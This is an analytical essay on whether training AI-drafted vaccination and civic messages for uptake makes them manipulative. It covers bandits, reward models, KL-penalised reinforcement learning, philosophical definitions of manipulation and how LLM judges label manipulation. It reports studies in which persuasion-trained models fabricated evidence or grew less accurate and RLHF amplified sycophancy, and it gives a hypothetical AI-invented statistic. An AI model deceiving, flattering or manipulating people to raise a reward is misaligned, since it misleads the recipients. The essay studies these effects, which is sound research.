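# Does training AI health and civic messages for uptake make them manipulative?

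## How AI messages are optimized for uptake

Public health agencies, election campaigns and charities send messages to get people to do something: take a vaccine, vote, sign a petition, give money. A message's uptake is the response its sender wants. Senders have long compared wordings and kept whichever got more uptake. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make this much faster because they can draft hundreds of versions in minutes. Developers can now also train a model on people's responses, so that its next drafts resemble the ones that worked. This process doesn't require the drafts to be honest or fair. If fear, guilt or a made-up number works better than evidence, the same process that improves a flu reminder could also make it manipulative.

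Senders test messages because it is hard to judge in advance which wording will work best. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to emphasize gains or losses. The average differences were small, and no option was reliably more persuasive.

It is hard to say how many health departments already use AI this way. Harrison (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records for accounts of AI tools in everyday use in high-income countries, excluding outbreaks, and found eight reports, three of them about chatbots. The practice is further along in advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that Meta trained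 on Facebook click data to rewrite advertisers' text, and suggest also using the method for vaccination campaigns.

### Six versions of one flu message

Suppose a county health department wants to text its patients before flu season, and an AI model drafts six versions:

1. Trial results: how many flu cases the vaccine prevented per thousand people in a named trial.
2. A patient's true story: a local man describes his two weeks in hospital.
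3. A frightening image of a patient on a ventilator, with advice on where to get the shot and how soon it protects.
4. "A dose is reserved for you at your appointment tomorrow."
5. A guilt appeal: "Your grandmother is counting on you not to bring the flu home."
6. An invented statistic: "The shot cuts your risk of hospital by 97 percent," a figure nobody ever measured.

An evidence appeal offers facts or reasons that bear on whether the shot is worth having. An emotional appeal arouses a feeling such as fear, guilt or hope, and a narrative appeal describes what happened to a particular person. Social pressure invokes what other people do, expect or will think. These types overlap (the grandmother text uses both guilt and social pressure), and the reserved-dose message fits none of them neatly. Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested almost exactly the same wording in *Effects of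 Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*. They designed it to make vaccination look like the expected action, to draw on the norm of returning favours, and to make patients feel that the dose was already theirs. Behavioural scientists call this a nudge, meaning a change in presentation that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much.

A non-rational appeal is one that works by something other than evidence or argument. It isn't necessarily irrational or wrong, since a frightening picture can accurately convey a real danger. The invented statistic is a lie, even though it has the form of evidence. The text saying a dose is reserved is true only if the clinic has set one aside.

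### From split tests to trained models

In an A/B test, the department divides its patients at random into six groups, sends each group one version, counts vaccinations, and uses the most effective version from then on. *A guide to megastudies* describes a very large test of this kind, in which researchers in fall 2020 randomly assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart Pharmacy patients to one of 22 flu-shot texts or to no text, and counted vaccinations over three months. Telling patients that a shot was "waiting" for them and sending repeated reminders were among the most effective approaches, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*.

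Adaptive allocation sends more people the better-performing versions of a message while a test is still running, whereas an A/B test keeps sending the losing versions until it ends. *Adaptive Experimental Design*, by Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, describes the most common rule, Thompson sampling, for outcomes such as registering to vote or giving to charity. The algorithm begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each version. After each batch of people, a version with s successes and f failures gets a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is given the results. The algorithm uses these curves to compute the probability that each version is the best, then assigns the next batch in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose the department tries two versions on 100 people each, and 40 people get vaccinated after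 the first and 30 after the second. The probability that the first is better is about 93 percent, so roughly 93 of the next 100 people receive it. The calculation is the same for any outcome the sender counts as a success, whether or not that outcome benefits anyone.

Adaptive experiments need many more people when the best message is only slightly better than the others. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide for social scientists, gives two simulated trials with eight treatments and a control group. When the best version succeeded 20 percent of the time and everything else 10 percent, the algorithm settled on the winner after 2,300 people. When the best version succeeded only 12 percent of the time, it needed 23,810. The method was also used outside simulations in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort,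 Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022), which tested ways to reduce the sharing of COVID-19 misinformation with about 15,000 Facebook Messenger users.

These algorithms are called bandits, after the slot machine. A bandit chooses from a set of options, and in the simplest case people write all of them. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, 2025) combined a bandit with a language model. Each day, the bandit picked one of four types of appeal for each person (self-monitoring, gains, losses or comparison with others), and the language model wrote the message.

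A sender can also filter a model's drafts before anyone sees them by using a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a message will score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted shift. The reward model doesn't change the chatbot, so it can only select from replies the chatbot would have written anyway. The gain in persuasion was smaller for leading commercial models than for open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because the commercial models' drafts resemble one another more.

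Reinforcement learning changes the writer. For AdLlama, Jiang and colleagues went back to old Facebook ads in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and the same targeting. Each pair of texts yielded one training example, with the text that had the higher click-through rate marked as preferred. A reward model learned to score texts so that the preferred one came out ahead. The language model then wrote ads, received scores, and became more likely to write whatever scored well. For an original ad x and a rewrite y, training maximized the average of

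r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

where r is the reward model's score and KL measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of the model it started as. The weights β and α set how strongly training penalizes that movement and the length of the text. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama raised click-through from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, compared with a model that had only learned to imitate curated ads.

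The formula includes a length penalty because without it the model tended to write ads that were too long. Length is easy to notice and count. The formula has no similar term for false urgency or accuracy, and a health department that copied it would have to add one.

Outcome-only training rewards a model for persuading and ignores how it did so. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a nearly pure case in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. One model plays the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials. A second model plays the juror and estimates the probability of a conviction after each of three turns. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A sound inference and a fabricated witness receive the same reward if they move the juror equally.

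### What counts as a success

All these methods need a number to maximize, and a flu campaign could use any of several. Clicks are fast and plentiful. Jiang and colleagues used them as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (Çat, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used them to judge vaccine ads that reached nearly 15 million people in six countries, counting those who went on to a government sign-up site. Ratings measure how convincing or helpful people find a message. Stated intention is what people say they will do. Belief change is the difference between opinions before and after a message. It can be measured in real people or, as with the model playing the juror, in a simulated audience, where a language model stands in for people and scores how far a message changed its opinion. Recorded behaviour is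 what people did, such as a vaccination in the health record or a gift in the charity's account. One experiment can collect several of these measures. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), readers rated each donation appeal, could click Like or Dislike, and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus.

The department wants to change recorded behaviour, but that is the hardest signal to learn from. Even with more than 3,300 patients per message, the smallest difference in vaccination that Buttenheim and colleagues could expect to detect was 3.2 percentage points, which is large for a change of wording. Turnout is even harder to use because, as EGAP points out, everyone votes at about the same time, so the result arrives too late to adjust the messages. Campaigns therefore have good reason to optimize for a substitute measure, which can rank messages differently than recorded behaviour would.

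The reserved-dose trial shows why a reply that predicts which patients will get vaccinated may not predict which message will get more of them vaccinated. Patients could text back "Y" to say they wanted the shot. Of those told that a dose was reserved for them, 31.5 percent did so, against 26.5 percent of those told that shots would be available, a clear difference. Their vaccination rates were 34.6 and 33.2 percent, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Replies strongly predicted whether a given patient would get vaccinated: 79 percent of those who texted "Y" did, against 16 percent of the rest. If the extra replies had reflected the same difference in vaccination, the reserved wording would have raised the vaccination rate by about 3.2 points. The observed increase was 1.4 points, give or take slightly more than two, so the trial does not rule out the larger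 figure. But a system that learned from replies would have strongly favored the reserved wording, even though the health records did not confirm that it increased vaccination.

The ranking of messages sometimes reverses when the signal is what people say they will do rather than what they do. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) tested reminders sent to patients of a Los Angeles health system. Telling patients to "claim your dose" raised vaccination by 1.1 percentage points over a reminder without those words, and adding a link to a two-minute video correcting misconceptions had no further effect. In an online survey, the video increased people's intention to get vaccinated, but the "claim your dose" wording did not. The two audiences differed (nine in ten of the patients were 65 or older), so the signal may not explain the whole reversal.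 Still, a health department that pretested these messages by survey would have kept the video and dropped the wording, so the choice of signal can by itself change which appeals are used.

Attitudes and intentions may usually be good substitutes for behaviour when comparing messages. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effects within 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Some apparent conflicts between these measures are noise. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports a Swedish trial in which asking people for arguments to persuade others raised intentions by a statistically significant 2.7 percentage points and vaccinations by an insignificant 1.3, so both estimates were positive. But an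 optimizer picks the messages that score highest on the substitute, and messages whose score overstates their real effect will be more common among those than in a random sample.

### Three separate claims

The charge that training for uptake makes messages manipulative bundles three claims together, and they can come apart.

One claim is that feedback favours non-rational appeals, meaning that more people get vaccinated after seeing a frightening image, a guilt appeal or a message that a dose is reserved for them than after seeing trial results. This is a claim about people, and its truth doesn't depend on language models.

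Optimization may not follow the feedback. The differences in feedback between messages may be too small to detect, a penalty may hold the model close to where it started, or staff may choose which drafts go out, as Meta's advertisers do. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a small diabetes trial in which an algorithm chose the features of daily texts to 29 patients and learned from pill-taking recorded by electronic bottles. Patients took 81 percent of their medication on days when the text warned of bad consequences and 76 percent on days when it promised good ones. Yet over the months the algorithm sent fewer warnings and more promises. A forecast based on these averages would have got the direction of that change wrong. The algorithm was fitting messages to individual patients,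 so the raw averages are a poor guide to what it had learned.

The mix of appeals can also be lopsided when no reward is used. Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, only asked ChatGPT to make real vaccine messages "more interesting", and it added exclamation marks and phrases like "Don't wait!" When Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, let language models write daily exercise messages freely, the models relied heavily on a single technique, while bandit algorithms kept trying several. Urgent or monotonous messages alone are therefore not evidence of drift, meaning a change in the mix of appeals that optimization caused and the operator did not request. To show drift, researchers need to compare the trained model with the same model before training.

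The remaining claim is that the resulting messages are manipulative, meaning roughly that they influence people by misleading them or by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about the exact criterion. On many accounts, nobody has manipulated anyone if the patient's true story gets more uptake and the system learns to tell true stories, even though the appeal is non-rational. But if the invented statistic gets more uptake, feedback has favoured something that looks like evidence, and the department is deceiving its patients. This second possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded people more when instructed to supply facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

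## When an appeal to emotion or story is manipulation

Most people would call the grandmother text more manipulative than the trial results. They would probably say that the trial results offer reasons, while the grandmother text works on feelings. Philosophers have been trying to turn that answer into a definition since at least the 1970s, and they still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most of their proposals into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also covers philosophers who doubt that any definition will work. The disagreement matters for flu texts because the same message can be manipulative under one definition but not another.

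### The argument that emotional appeals always manipulate

The simplest case against emotional appeals has four premises:

1. Rational persuasion influences people by offering evidence and arguments that they can examine.
2. A frightening picture, a guilt appeal or a patient's story influences people by some other route.
3. An influence that takes some other route, while leaving people's options as they were, bypasses their reasoning.
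4. Bypassing someone's reasoning is manipulation.

If all four are true, the patient's story, the frightening image and the grandmother text are manipulative even when they are completely accurate.

The claim that bypassing reason is manipulation looks strongest for subliminal advertising. If flashing "Drink Coke" too briefly to notice made people drink Coke, nobody would call it persuasion. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such techniques almost certainly work far less well than people imagine.) But the patient who gets the grandmother text reads it, thinks about his grandmother, and decides. The text bypasses reason only if the phrase covers any influence other than evidence and argument. That definition is too broad, because it would also make it manipulative to show graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs, ask a bully to imagine being bullied, or wear a suit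 to an interview. The argument needs the strict meaning of "bypass" to make premise 4 plausible and the loose meaning to make premise 3 true.

Premise 2 also has a problem, because feelings can be right or wrong about the world. Fear is wrong when there is no danger or when it is out of proportion to the danger. But a man who accepts that flu could kill his grandmother and feels no concern isn't reasoning better than one who worries. Some guilt about skipping the shot is likewise fitting if doing so really puts her at risk, because the text then gives him a moral reason to get it. Even researchers who want to limit AI manipulation accept part of this. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper led from Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) grant that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account.

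A story can be evidence too, though only about some things. The local man's story proves that flu can put someone like him in hospital for two weeks, and it conveys what that is like, which a rate per thousand cannot. But it is almost no evidence about how often this happens, because it would be equally true if one flu patient in ten ended up in hospital or one in ten thousand.

So the blanket argument fails. But if some emotional appeals are rational, someone still has to determine which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer. For appeals to fear, the answer depends on how much fear the risk warrants, and it is hard to say, for example, how frightened of flu a healthy thirty-year-old should be.

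### Faulty mental states

Noggle (1996) observes in *Manipulative Actions* that ordinarily decent people, who would never rob or assault anyone, often manipulate their friends and families. On Noggle's account, they do so by trying to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The best example is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and provokes unwarranted jealousy, which Othello then acts on.

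The account handles emotional appeals well because it counts a frightening message as manipulative only if the fear is inflated. It has trouble with nagging, since a teenager who asks for a phone forty times until a parent gives in hasn't necessarily planted a false belief or a misplaced emotion. The same is true of open peer pressure, which is why some philosophers treat non-coercive pressure as a separate form of manipulation. Noggle has since proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which would be another kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether others will find this convincing.

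Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines whether an appeal is manipulative. Some hold that a manipulator must try to induce a mental state that he himself regards as faulty, and others that the state must actually be faulty. The difference matters when an AI system helps write the message. Suppose a language model invents the 97 percent figure, and the health department's staff believe it and send it out. The staff think they have given patients a good reason to get vaccinated, so they are not manipulators on the first view, but they may be on the second, because the message gave patients a false belief.

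### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them. Deception is one way to manipulate someone, but manipulation doesn't require planting a false belief.

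Framing effects fit this view well. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when a surgeon describes a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent death rate. The two descriptions are equally true, and few patients would cite the wording as their reason. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that secrecy clearly distinguishes manipulation from coercion. The two are otherwise hard to tell apart because both give one person some control over another, but someone who coerces, such as a mugger, wants the victim to know exactly what he is doing.

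But plenty of manipulation happens in the open. Klenk uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel terribly guilty, and she cancels. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply to such cases that an influence we can see becomes one more thing to weigh, and that a visible guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. That seems strained for Janice, whose father got what he wanted. Their reply is harder still to apply to a case from Moti Gorin that Klenk also discusses. Adams wants a promotion that might go to Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, so Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse.

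The hidden-influence view oddly implies that the grandmother text would stop being manipulative if a health department added the line "We are using guilt because it works." That would hold even if the text produced the same guilt and the same number of vaccinations.

### Self-interest

Barnhill's own definition resembles Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, in ways that are typically not in that person's self-interest, or probably not in the present context. The self-interest condition exempts some kind distortions, such as a friend telling a nervous speaker that her talk is wonderful when it is merely fine. The friend has given her a false belief, but "manipulation" seems a harsh word for it.

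The natural objection is that people can manipulate others to help them. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The tactic helps her, but it would still have been better to find another way.

Barnhill can answer that the tactic is of a kind that typically harms people. Whether a vaccination campaign's invented statistic is manipulation then depends largely on how broadly one describes the tactic. False beliefs about medicines are typically bad for the people who hold them, so the statistic is manipulation if the tactic is described as spreading such beliefs. It may not be if the tactic is described more narrowly, as spreading false beliefs that lead people to get a flu shot, since those may typically be good for them. The narrower description gives the department an excuse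 for lying to its patients whenever it is confident that the shot will benefit them. The broader one seems better, because the lie takes away patients' ability to judge the medicine for themselves. Charities can't use the excuse so easily, because a donation costs the donor money.

### The six messages

The table applies three of these criteria to the flu texts. Barnhill's verdicts follow the middle column, subject to the dispute about self-interest.

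| Message | Works by something other than evidence or argument | Induces a faulty mental state | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | No | No, if the trial is typical | No |
| Patient's true story | Yes | Only if readers come to overrate the risk | No |
| Frightening image with advice | Yes | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | No |
| "A dose is reserved for you" | Yes | Yes if the clinic holds no dose, otherwise doubtful | Probably |
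| Grandmother and guilt | Yes | Only if the guilt is excessive or misplaced | No |
| Invented 97 percent | No, on its face | Yes | Yes |

The left-hand column misclassifies the invented statistic. A rule against non-rational appeals would allow a fabricated figure, because it looks exactly like evidence, and would block the true story. Defenders of the rule can exclude the figure by counting only true facts as evidence, but the rule then depends mostly on an added test for truth.

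The grandmother text is hard to judge because the department sends it in bulk. Some recipients live with a frail grandmother, for whom a vaccinated household matters, while others have a grandmother who died years ago. The same words can produce fitting concern in one patient and baseless guilt in another, so whether the text is manipulative doesn't depend on its wording alone.

If the clinic does hold a dose for the patient, the reserved-dose text is the one that probably counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence view but may not under the faulty-state view. Buttenheim and colleagues designed the wording to make patients feel they owned the dose, and few patients would notice this. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call a similar nudge, placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria, "plausibly manipulative", but add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified.

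### How a true statistic can mislead

The trial results pass every test in the table, provided the trial is typical. Suppose five equally large and careful trials of a flu vaccine found that it prevented 4, 6, 8, 9 and 23 cases per thousand people, an average of 10. The department texts its patients that "in a clinical trial, the vaccine prevented 23 flu cases per thousand people." The text is accurate, but readers who take it at face value will think the vaccine is more than twice as effective as the evidence suggests.

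On Noggle's account, this is manipulation if the department does it knowingly, because it produces a false belief and keeps attention off the other four trials, which matter just as much. It is also hidden influence, because recipients can't tell from a text message what the sender left out. Even without a dishonest employee, an A/B test of five truthful texts, one per trial, will tend to pick the one with the 23 if bigger numbers persuade more people.

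Suppose the department chose the patient's story because his illness was typical of people hospitalized with flu, and the text also gives the number of people per thousand who end up in hospital. Readers come away moved, with roughly the right idea of the risk. The trial result misleads them and the story doesn't, even though the story is the non-rational appeal.

El-Sayed and colleagues note that a sound argument doesn't count as rational persuasion if it uses technical language the audience can't follow. For example, a text full of confidence intervals could impress patients without informing them.

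### Manipulation without intentions

Many of these definitions assume that a manipulator intends to manipulate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum include intention in theirs, and Noggle's 1996 definition describes an attempt. A bandit algorithm that sends the guilt text to more patients is updating counts of successes and failures, so it isn't attempting anything in the ordinary sense.

One could look for the intention among the staff, but they may have intended only to get more people vaccinated, and may never have read the winning text. One could also attribute intentions to the software. That is less far-fetched for a language model than for a bandit algorithm, but the charge of manipulation would then depend on resolving a separate dispute about machine minds.

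These definitions require intention in order to exclude accidental influence. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* uses a weaker requirement to do this, that the influence be non-accidental. A text message that appeals to guilt and was chosen because it performed best in a test meets that requirement. The system sent patients that wording because earlier patients had responded to it, and would otherwise have sent something else.

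In the encyclopedia's summary, Klenk's definition of manipulation requires only that someone influence another person by some method while disregarding whether that method reveals reasons to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he switches to "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. His example is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. They may choose their posts carefully, but they don't choose them in order to inform anyone.

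This closely describes an uptake reward, which depends only on the response a message gets. A system trained on it can select very precisely for words that work without taking any account of why they work.

Klenk's definition also seems to make it manipulative to send the honest trial results if they are sent because they won the A/B test. Many people would resist that, since the patients received a good reason and responded to it. Perhaps calling the message manipulative is best understood as a criticism of the sender. Similarly, if a politician tells the truth only because a focus group liked it, voters may have no complaint about what they were told, but they have good grounds not to rely on the politician's next speech.

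A department can therefore also change whether a message counts as manipulative without changing its text. If a doctor reviews every draft before the test and rejects any that doesn't give patients an accurate reason for having the shot, the remaining messages are selected partly for the reasons they give. A filter that removed only false claims would do less, because it would pass the reserved-dose text whenever the clinic had doses in the fridge, even though the text gives no reason to want one.

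### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Whether a message is manipulative is a separate question from whether it has bad results. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm but does not always lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone might follow good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

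Vaccination campaigns often raise the opposite case. If an invented statistic persuades an elderly man to get vaccinated, the deception harms him but the vaccine probably helps him. Many philosophers think such manipulation is wrong to some degree but that enough good can outweigh the wrong. Calling a message manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether to send it.

The distinction also affects what researchers measure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of people's conversations with an AI model, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and the amount people's beliefs and behaviour changed as a proxy for outcome harm. They acknowledge that a change is harmful only if it goes against the person's interests. If a health department used the outcome measure without that condition,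 it would count every extra vaccination as harm.

### From definitions to labels

To find out whether training makes a model more manipulative, researchers have to label thousands of messages, usually with another language model as the judge, and they must give the judge a list of things to look for. Two such lists differ on whether appeals to emotion or story count as manipulation.

El-Sayed and colleagues define an output as manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition does not mention intention. They classify guilt appeals, fearmongering and social conformity pressure, which can include statements about what most other people do, as "manipulative strategies". They classify cherry-picking and framing separately as changes to the "choice environment", which they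 rank as less risky. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and shame a client's body in the same session.

Akbulut and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that map, consulted outside experts and reduced it to eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, social conformity pressure, the maligning of other groups, and two kinds of induced doubt, about one's surroundings and about one's own perception. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a real danger or makes one up, which is roughly Noggle's standard. An appeal to guilt has no such condition, so making someone feel bad about a real failing also counts. The definition of false urgency covers pressing people to act by "emphasising a limited timeframe", so even an honest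 reminder that the clinic closes on Friday could fit.

Wei and colleagues, whose model played the prosecutor in historical trials, use a list of 42 strategies, 31 of them "aligned" and 11 "misaligned". The aligned ones include storytelling, time pressure, scarcity, and appeals to guilt, fear or anger. They also include priming, which the list describes as often unconscious and which is a clear example of hidden influence. The misaligned strategies either distort facts, as false information does, or coerce, as threats do.

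| Message | Eight cues (Akbulut and colleagues) | 42 strategies (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results, typical trial | None | Aligned |
| Patient's true story | None | Aligned |
| Frightening image with advice | Fear, if it exaggerates | Aligned |
| Reserved dose, true | Possibly urgency or scarcity | Aligned |
| Grandmother and guilt | Guilt | Aligned |
| Invented 97 percent | No clear match | Misaligned |
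| Trial results, best of five trials | None | Aligned |

Each list suits the setting it came from. Akbulut and colleagues were studying threats to people's ability to deliberate, and El-Sayed and colleagues' wider map has a separate category for deception. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor a fixed file of evidence, so they could check claims against it, and fabrication was the obvious thing to look for.

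Some of the definitions also overlap. Wei and colleagues classify "negative emotion appeal" as aligned and "threats" as misaligned, but both include using negative consequences to persuade someone. A judge could plausibly put "you could end up on a ventilator" under either. Storytelling counts as aligned, but presenting an anecdote as if it were part of the official record is a distortion.

### What this does to a measurement of drift

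Suppose that before a model is trained for uptake, it writes 100 flu texts, all fair summaries of trial results. After the training, it writes 60 fair summaries and 40 texts of some other kind.

If the 40 texts are guilt appeals, the eight-cue measure rises from 0 to 40 percent and the share of texts with a misaligned strategy stays at 0. If they contain invented statistics, the misaligned share rises to 40 percent and the eight-cue measure may not change. If they quote only the most favorable of five trials, both measures stay at 0. Two teams using different measures could therefore reach opposite findings about drift in the same model without either making a mistake.

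Which cues a team lists as manipulative could change its headline result considerably. Fear and guilt were among the most common cues in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, and a team that considered them legitimate would have reported a much lower rate. Wei and colleagues found that training multiplied fabrications, an increase that counting the eight cues would not obviously capture.

The judges' reliability is another difficulty. On clear examples, Akbulut and colleagues' judge matched expert labels 95 percent of the time. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, the updated judge agreed with human raters on only 57 percent. In a small comparison on those hard cases, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance, and with laypeople even less. Optimization could make this worse, because it would still reward a guilt appeal just mild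 enough to avoid being labeled manipulative.

Wei and colleagues report better agreement, 95 percent across 30 transcripts, but their annotators reviewed verdicts the judge had already given. They also checked only the 11 misaligned strategies. A rise in storytelling or fear appeals would show up in the aligned labels, and the paper reports no human check of those.

Researchers could avoid the clash by not using a single manipulation score. Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. To measure drift this way, researchers would count guilt appeals, fear appeals, stories and false claims separately, before and after training, and record whether each emotional appeal matches the facts. Readers with different definitions could then add up the counts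 they consider relevant.

Selective evidence would still be missing, because the text alone doesn't reveal it. To recognize that the message about 23 cases is selective, a judge needs to see all five trials. Wei and colleagues' judge receives the full evidence file when it checks for false claims, so it could also count omissions. But their game's rules let the prosecutor hold evidence back, and no label on their list penalizes this.

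## The formal argument that rewards change the mix of appeals

We can use simple mathematics to predict how training for uptake should change a model's mix of appeals. We start from the formula that Jiang and colleagues used to train AdLlama, but leave out its length penalty.

### How a reward reweights messages

Let p0(m) be the probability that the untrained model writes message m, and p(m) the probability after training. The reward for the message is r(m), and b sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untrained model. Training looks for the p that maximizes

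Σ p(m) · r(m) − b · Σ p(m) · log(p(m)/p0(m))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL term. At the best p, moving a sliver of probability from one message to another gains nothing, so r(m) − b · log(p(m)/p0(m)) must be the same for every message. (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the calculus.) Solving for p gives

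p(m) = p0(m) · exp(r(m)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each message's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, compare this to updating a belief, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. They also show what happens without the penalty: the best strategy is to write the single top-scoring text every time.

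*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that real training only approximates this result. The formula describes where training tends to go, but an actual run may stop before reaching that point or end up elsewhere.

### Guilt appeals at 10 percent

Suppose guilt appeals make up 10 percent of the untrained model's flu texts, the reward is the probability that a patient gets vaccinated, and b is 0.02. If every guilt appeal yields uptake 5 percentage points higher than every other text, training multiplies the odds of a guilt appeal by exp(0.05/0.02), or about 12. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 12:9, so guilt appeals make up about 58 percent of the trained model's texts. If they instead yield uptake 5 points lower, their share falls to about 1 percent.

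| Effect of guilt on uptake | Share after training, b = 0.02 | Share after training, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| +5 points | 58% | 15% |
| +1 point | 15% | 11% |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| −1 point | 6% | 9% |
| −5 points | 1% | 6% |

Five points is a large gain for a change of wording. The "claim your dose" reminder gained 1.1 points in the trial by Dai and colleagues, and an advantage of that size would raise a 10 percent share to about 16 percent at the stronger setting. The values of b are illustrative.

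The formula therefore predicts that training exaggerates whatever difference in uptake already exists between manipulative and other appeals. Training would make messages more manipulative only if manipulative appeals already get more uptake, and trials on people are the only way to find out whether they do.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this and tested it on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the selected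 answer agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on questions where corrections had.

Their result also shows that the size of the shift depends on how much the original model's messages vary. If the model almost never writes guilt appeals, they will stay rare after training unless the reward difference is very large or the penalty very weak.

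### Why average effects can mislead

The table assumes that all guilt appeals work equally well. Suppose instead that texts without guilt appeals each get 30 percent of patients vaccinated, while nine in ten guilt appeals get 28 percent and the remaining one in ten gets 38 percent. Guilt appeals then average 29 percent, one point below the other texts. A trial that compared typical guilt appeals with typical alternatives would suggest that training will make guilt appeals rarer.

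When b is 0.02, the share of guilt appeals rises from 10 to 39 percent because the exponential lets the few excellent ones outweigh all the poor ones. With a penalty ten times stronger, the share falls slightly, as their average score would suggest. Shapira and colleagues note that a few very high-scoring answers can likewise reverse the direction of drift in sycophancy as optimization gets stronger. Trials of average messages are therefore a better guide to gentle optimization than to aggressive optimization.

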